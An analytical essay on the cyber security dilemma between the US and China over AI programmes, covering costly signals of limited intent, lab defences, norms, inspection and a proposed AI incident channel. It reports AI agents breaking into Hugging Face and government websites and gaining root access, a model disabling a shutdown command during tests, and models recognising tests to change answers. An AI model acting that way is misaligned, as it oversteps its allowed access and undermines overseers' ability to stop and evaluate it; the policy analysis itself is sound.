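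Suppose sabotage would delay the target by three months, and the target loses 5 in ordinary losses for each month of delay, or 15 in total. It could prevent the sabotage by disabling the servers the rival's hackers work from, at a loss of 10. If it ignores the risk of retaliation, acting is worthwhile when the chance of sabotage is above 10 ÷ 15, or 67 per cent. Now suppose arriving first is worth 1,000 and a three-month delay has a 25 per cent chance of letting the rival overtake the target. The expected loss from sabotage rises to 15 + 250, or 265, and the threshold falls to 10 ÷ 265, or about 4 per cent. A target that thinks the chance of sabotage is 5 per cent would therefore act only in the second case.

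The target could instead pause its training for a month and rebuild its systems, which would be less provocative. But if that month carries a 5 per cent chance of losing the race, the expected loss from pausing is 5 + 50, or 55, and pausing is worthwhile only when the chance of sabotage is above 21 per cent. A target that believes the race is decisive therefore has more to lose by stopping to search for the intruder, and is more tempted to move against the rival.

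A secure lead raises the threshold for acting. On the day the advisory appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models. If he is nearly right, and a three-month delay would give China only a 1 per cent chance of overtaking, the expected loss falls to 25 and the threshold rises to 40 per cent. Sabotage that only causes delay is therefore most alarming when the race is close and the target believes the winner will keep its advantage.

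## What could make a limited aim credible

If a state breaks into a rival's network only to watch and the rival finds out, the state would usually want the rival to know its aim was limited. Telling the rival achieves nothing, because a state planning sabotage would say the same. The intruding state needs a costly signal, an act that a state planning an attack would be unwilling to perform.

To signal a limited aim credibly, an intruder has to give up something that a saboteur needs and a spy can do without. A large sacrifice is not always a good signal. Suppose a spy values staying in the network at 30, for the information, a saboteur values it at 50, for the option of attacking, and either can stay if the target takes him for a spy. If the signal requires each of them to give up 20, both will send it and the target learns nothing. If each must give up 40, only the saboteur will send it,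 and a target that treats the sacrifice as proof of a limited aim will mistake him for a spy. If the spy must give up 10 and the saboteur 60, only the spy will send it.

The signal must also limit what the intruder can do with the access later, because a genuine spy may get new orders. In the earlier example, the target acted when it put the chance of an attack above 10 per cent, so a 12 per cent chance that a spy would turn to sabotage was enough to make it act. A remedy can reduce this risk even if it reveals nothing about the intruder's aims. If the target's engineers cut the 12 per cent to 2, the total risk falls from about 16 per cent to about 7, and the target can hold back even though it still sees a 5 per cent chance that the intruder is already a saboteur.

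### Restraint by the intruder

The intruder could hold back in at least four ways. The entries below are inferences from what spying and sabotage require.

| Restraint | What a spy gives up | What a saboteur gives up | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying out of power, cooling and other control systems | Very little | The quickest way to do physical damage | Entering them later from elsewhere in the network |
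| Taking no rights to alter data | Some reach, because administrators' accounts open more of the network | Most means of attack | Capturing a more powerful account |
| Leaving quickly | Any view of later events | The access itself | Coming back the same way |
| Keeping spy agencies apart from military cyber commands | Some shared tools and staff | Ready-made access to targets | An order to hand the access over |

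A state that only wants to watch an AI programme could signal this by staying out of its control systems, and would probably lose little intelligence because those systems hold few secrets. But some saboteurs may stay out too, because they prefer to corrupt training data or code. Consider a target that thinks there is a 20 per cent chance an intruder is a saboteur, and expects 60 per cent of saboteurs but no spies to enter the control systems. If it searches those systems thoroughly and finds them clean, it can lower its estimate to about 9 per cent. Saboteurs can anticipate this, however, and stay out to avoid suspicion. If 90 per cent of them stay out, a clean search lowers the estimate only to about 18 per cent.

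A government could go further and publicly promise to stay out of civilian control systems everywhere. Any implant traced to it would then break the promise, whatever its purpose. But governments want access to these systems for tailored attacks. A state that kept the promise would lose much of its cyber deterrent, so its rival would have good reason to suspect cheating.

Read-only permission is a better signal of a limited aim, provided the target has found all the intruder's accounts, but it is easy to reverse. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that after breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's agents ran code on dozens of servers and gained root access, or full control, on one of them. An intruder who can expand his access like that is not limited much by his current permissions.

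Leaving quickly is the best way for an intruder to limit later use of its access, but only if the target can be sure that the intruder has gone, which it usually can't. The intruder could write an expiry date into its code for investigators to read, but if it can update the code, it can also change the date. A state that wants warning of a dangerous capability also has to keep looking, so leaving would defeat the purpose of the intrusion.

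Unlike the other three measures, separating the agencies is visible to a rival before it finds any intruder. General Nakasone headed both the NSA and Cyber Command, so a foreign government had no reason to think that one couldn't use the other's access. Giving the agencies separate leaders, staff and tools would mean some duplication for a state that only spies. It would hinder a state preparing for war more, because its planners would have to find their own way into each network. But a president could order the spies to hand over their access, and outsiders would probably not know.

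Secrecy hides most other restraint until the target discovers an intruder, and even then the target sees a biased sample of intrusions. If a rival makes 20 intrusions lasting a month and 5 lasting two years, each with a 5 per cent chance of discovery per month, the target finds on average one of the short intrusions and about 3.5 of the long ones. Nearly four-fifths of the intrusions it finds are long, although only one-fifth of all the intrusions were, so the rival gets little credit for keeping most of them short.

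The intruder could get around this by telling the target where a foothold was. Disclosure would destroy the access, so a saboteur would not reveal a foothold he needed, but he might reveal one if he had six others. A spy would also be reluctant, because the target could use the information to find his other operations. Lindsay notes in the roundtable by Nye and colleagues that intruders protect their sources, which is as much a reason to expect few disclosures as to expect few attacks.

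### Buchanan's remedies

Buchanan thinks states can mitigate the security dilemma but not escape it. In Slayton's summary, his book recommends better baseline defences, more trust between the most capable states, and costly signals that make the whole system safer, such as enabling stronger encryption and disclosing zero-days. She notes that an earlier chapter argues that arms control, defensive doctrines and unilateral restraint all fail to signal peaceful aims in cyberspace. The two chapters are easier to reconcile if the difference is whether rivals can see the signal, since a rival can install the patch for a disclosed flaw but can't observe that a state has refrained from an intrusion.

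Baseline defences help by keeping intruders out, not by signalling intent. Buchanan observes that most successful intrusions exploit known flaws that the owner could have patched. Baseline defences also reduce the harm a state risks if it does not intrude on others, so in the stag hunt it needs less trust to cooperate.

Better defences could, however, make each discovered intrusion more alarming. Suppose spies make 950 of 1,000 attempted intrusions and saboteurs make the other 50. If better defences stop 80 per cent of the spies but only half of the saboteurs, because saboteurs try harder, 190 spies and 25 saboteurs still get in. The target is much safer because it faces half as many saboteurs, but their share of its intruders has risen from 5 per cent to about 12. If spies are just as determined as saboteurs, the share doesn't change. A state that wants the information badly enough to get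 past good defences may therefore look more dangerous than it is.

Trust between governments would help, but it is hard to see how two rivals would build it, and trust between leaders lasts only while they are in office. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Even if Xi believed him, American implants in Chinese networks could outlast Trump's presidency.

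Disclosing a zero-day is better evidence of a limited aim, because a saboteur who needed the flaw would keep quiet. Once the maker issues a patch, the discloser loses that way into every machine whose owner installs it, and no later leader can restore it. But a state chooses which flaws to disclose. If it has ten and its war plans need two, it can disclose eight and still attack. In 2015 the NSA said that it had disclosed more than 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it didn't say how long it had used them first. A rival can't tell whether the rest were trivial or the most useful. A patch also doesn't disable implants already in place, unless they depend on the flaw to keep working.

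Although encryption has other security benefits, a state's help in spreading it is poor evidence that the state only wants to spy, and may even suggest the opposite. Stronger encryption makes traffic harder to read from a cable, which greatly hinders a spy but matters much less to a saboteur, who needs to be inside the network anyway. A state that can no longer learn enough from passing traffic also has more reason to break into the computers at either end.

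### Systems in which reading cannot become control

The target has more control over an intruder's capabilities than over his intentions. An AI laboratory could send progress reports from a training run through a one-way link, hardware that carries data in only one direction. Someone who broke into the office network could follow the run but could not use that link to reach the machines doing the training. The laboratory could require two engineers, on separate computers, to approve any change to the training code. It could also store a cryptographic fingerprint of each dataset and saved model offline. The fingerprint is a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, so after finding an intruder, engineers would recalculate the fingerprints to learn whether he had altered anything.

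None of this requires the rival's cooperation, and it limits later use of the access even if the intruder's government changes its mind. It can also make the intruder's behaviour more informative. In an ordinary network, spies and saboteurs both want administrators' accounts, so finding an intruder with one reveals little about his aim. If spies can read what they want without such an account, an intruder who seeks the power to make changes becomes more suspicious. Suppose the defender starts with a 5 per cent estimate that an intruder is a saboteur, and that 90 per cent of saboteurs and 10 per cent of spies would still seek that power. An attempt then raises the estimate to about 32 per cent, while never trying despite having the opportunity lowers it to about 0.6 per cent.

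The obvious objection is that companies would rather keep all spies out. For model weights this is the only sensible policy, because reading them is enough to steal them. The design suits information that a developer might tolerate a rival seeing, such as the size and speed of a training run. It also leaves a few administrators with the power to make changes, and a foreign agent among them would have the access needed for sabotage from the first day at work. Fingerprints can't reveal corruption that happened before the laboratory calculated them.

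Good recovery helps in a different way. With offline copies of its models and hand-operated cooling valves, a laboratory might reduce its loss from sabotage from 100 to 30. If drastic action would still mean a loss of 10, the laboratory has reason to act only when the chance of an attack is above a third. Probably no other measure would make it as willing to wait while requiring so little diplomacy.

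### Promises about targets and purposes

In 2015, experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed at the United Nations on voluntary norms for state conduct in cyberspace. Under one of them, a state should not conduct or knowingly support activity, contrary to its obligations under international law, that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or otherwise impairs its service to the public. The norm does not mention presence in a network, so a state can enter a power company's systems, map its controls and leave an implant there for ten years without violating the norm, as long as it does not damage the systems or disrupt service.

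The norm therefore doesn't help the target when it needs help, because a state that intends to attack next year complies with it as fully as one that never intends to. If China was behind Volt Typhoon and was pre-positioning in American water companies, as the American agencies concluded, it could still say it had respected the norm.

A rule against any intrusion into control systems would work better, because finding an implant would show that the rule had been broken, whatever the implant's purpose. The target would still have to prove who planted it. States that rely on such access to deter each other are also unlikely to accept the rule, and it would be hard to apply to an AI laboratory, where spies and saboteurs would target mostly the same systems.

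In September 2015, Obama and Xi took a different approach by agreeing that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through networks "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The commitment distinguishes intrusions by purpose and does not restrict spying for national security. A victim can't observe the purpose when it finds the intruder, but the commitment was enforceable to the extent that the victim might learn the purpose later, for example if a foreign company brought out a suspiciously similar engine.

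The evidence on whether the agreement worked is mixed. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by groups it linked to China had fallen sharply, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye listed Xi's reorganisation of the military and American pressure among the possible causes. In 2018, Rob Joyce of the NSA said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed.

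A commitment like this would be harder still to apply to AI. The same stolen model weights could help a company sell a chatbot or an army plan an operation, so a government caught taking them could claim a security purpose, and the claim might be true. The commitment also doesn't address sabotage. It shows that two rivals can agree to forgo one use of their access without giving up any of the access itself.

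### Watching a rival's AI programme without breaking in

A state that could learn enough about a rival's AI programme by other means would have less reason to intrude. Satellite images, for example, show new data centres, their cooling equipment and their connections to the grid. Power use gives a rough upper limit on computing. If each chip needs two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a site supplied with 100 megawatts can run about 50,000 chips. But neither satellite images nor power use can show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

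Counting chips has also become harder. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip it could buy under licence, because it was building its own supply. American sales records would miss those domestic chips. They would also be misleading about chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, a practice the Commerce Department moved to restrict that November, and about smuggled chips. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the American government was investigating possible smuggling connected with Nvidia.

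Inspectors could settle many of these questions by entering the building. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) explains why states seldom let them. An agreement needs enough monitoring to assure each side that the other is complying, but monitoring can expose what an attacker needs to know. An agreement is therefore possible only when the least transparency that would reassure the rival is no more than the inspected state can safely allow. Coe and Vaynman find that this trade-off undermined arms control in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War. By their estimate, these three cases account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries.

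An inspector checking that a data centre was not running a forbidden training job would want to know where the chips were, how they were connected and what software they ran. A saboteur would want to know the same things first. The inspector enters by invitation, but after the agreement ends his government can still use what he learned, much as it could use a spy's access after a change of policy.

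But both numbers can change. Measures that make sabotage harder, such as one-way links and offline copies, raise *s*. Monitoring devices that reveal only whether a run exceeds an agreed size, not its code or data, would lower *a* if both sides trusted them.

*Dual Use Deception*, by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023), suggests that agreement is especially difficult to reach on AI. They classify technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the civilian economy. Inspectors must see more to detect a violation when the uses look alike, and each inspection reveals more information unrelated to the agreement when integration is deep. AI seems to present both problems, because the chips in a large data centre can serve a hospital or an air force, and a single company may have thousands of customers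 with secrets to protect.

Outside evaluators might avoid part of this problem. They can test what a model does without learning where its data centre's cooling pumps are, which suits a government that mainly wants to know whether a rival has a dangerous capability. China has few independent testers. Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) reports that one of them, Fangcun AI, found DeepSeek's latest lightweight model safer than earlier ones. In some tests, however, the model disabled a shutdown command to keep working. Fangcun's head, Xiaojian Li, warned that advanced models can recognise a test and change their answers.

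Evaluators can also test only the models a developer gives them. The model that most worries a rival may be one the developer hasn't disclosed, and the rival would learn of it only through an inspector, a spy or an employee who leaked it. Zilan Qian of the research organisation GovAI still expects more progress from technical researchers comparing evaluations than from binding agreements between governments. That seems right for the near future, and comparing evaluations would give each side some of the information it now has to steal.

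### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China have begun with a more modest step than inspection. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two presidents agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. On 20 September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent described the proposal as a way of communicating rather than anything like a treaty, and that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the talks.

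Later that week, at their summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

The two governments were to work out the details at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. The day before it opened, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI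 or a market crash.

The public accounts of the meeting do not resolve the issue he raised. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. In the Chinese account, relayed by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Neither account specifies who would respond to messages on the channel or what either side would have to report. The presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December.

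A hotline between governments depends on whether officials answer it and what they are able to say. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Officials who did answer would need to find out quickly what their own country's hackers and companies had been doing, and have permission to tell the other side.

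The promise of human involvement doesn't distinguish spying from sabotage, since a human can order either. But if both governments say that no machine may begin a major military operation, a government whose AI agents are found in a rival's power grid would have to admit either that a person sent them or that it lost control of them. The promise covers only "major" operations, however, and outsiders can't verify it. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* describes a stricter proposal that would require human control over consequential cyberattacks.

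### Intrusions that nobody ordered

Until recently, an investigator who traced a skilled intrusion to a rival country could assume that a person had intended it. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, have weakened that assumption. Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* reports that, besides the agents that broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI agents interfered with the websites of three American government departments and agencies, though OpenAI said none of these cases was a breach. Another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government site. The problem may not be only American. In October 2026, researchers reported that a fleet of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent had been seeking information from a map app. Tencent acknowledged "unintended web-browsing behavior" but said its own review had found no deliberate targeting.

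Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November 2026, called a hotline potentially "a step in the right direction", as quoted by The Straits Times. But he wrote that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not under deliberate attack.

An assurance over the phone does not make a limited aim credible by itself, because a saboteur would make the same call. Suppose that in 25 cases a government tells a rival that its agents acted without orders, and that this is true in 20 cases and a cover for sabotage in 5. The chance of sabotage after such a call is 20 per cent, which is too high for the target in the earlier example to wait. If real accidents are more common, and there are 80 true explanations for the same 5 false ones, the chance falls to about 6 per cent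 and the target waits. Frequent accidents would thus make honest explanations easier to believe, but they would also give saboteurs a good excuse, and more of them might use it.

The caller could also offer help that a saboteur would want to withhold. It could list every machine the agents had entered and every password they had taken, hand over the agents' logs, and shut the agents down while the victim watched the traffic stop. If 90 per cent of governments that had a real accident would do all this, but only 10 per cent of those planning sabotage would, the chance of sabotage in the first example drops from 20 per cent to under 3 per cent. The help also lets the victim close the security holes, which is essential even if the explanation is true, because passwords that an agent stole by accident would still work for a military hacker the next day.

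Governments may be unwilling to share this information. The logs could contain details of how a developer trains its models, and the government's own hackers might want to keep using the flaws the agents exploited. A saboteur with several routes into the network could also hand over a convincing list that left one out.

An honest government may also not know the truth in time. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI detected unusual activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face, and made its role public on 21 July. If the victim had been a Chinese state laboratory and Beijing had called Washington on 17 July, American officials could have denied responsibility in good faith, then had to retract the denial within the week. Beijing would have had less reason to believe their next one. Australia is a US ally, but its prime minister, Anthony Albanese,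 complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to tell his government about its own case.

Officials can also suspect AI when there has been no intrusion. After outages at Microsoft, several other companies and the Federal Aviation Administration that November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said a contact believed superintelligence could be responsible, though Mullin himself was 98 per cent certain the outages were not cyberattacks. Investigations pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. An incident channel would be useful for asking about such suspicions, even when the questions are embarrassing.

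A denial is most likely to be believed if the same office has previously admitted things it could have hidden. A government that reports its developers' accidents before the victim finds them loses some reputation each time, but it gives the rival a record by which to judge the next call. A patient saboteur could admit small accidents to make a large lie more believable later, but the record would take years to build and a single exposed lie could ruin it. Incentives currently discourage such admissions. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that Chinese laboratories are afraid to reveal anything that might hurt their reputation, and OpenAI expects its review of what its own models have done to take months.
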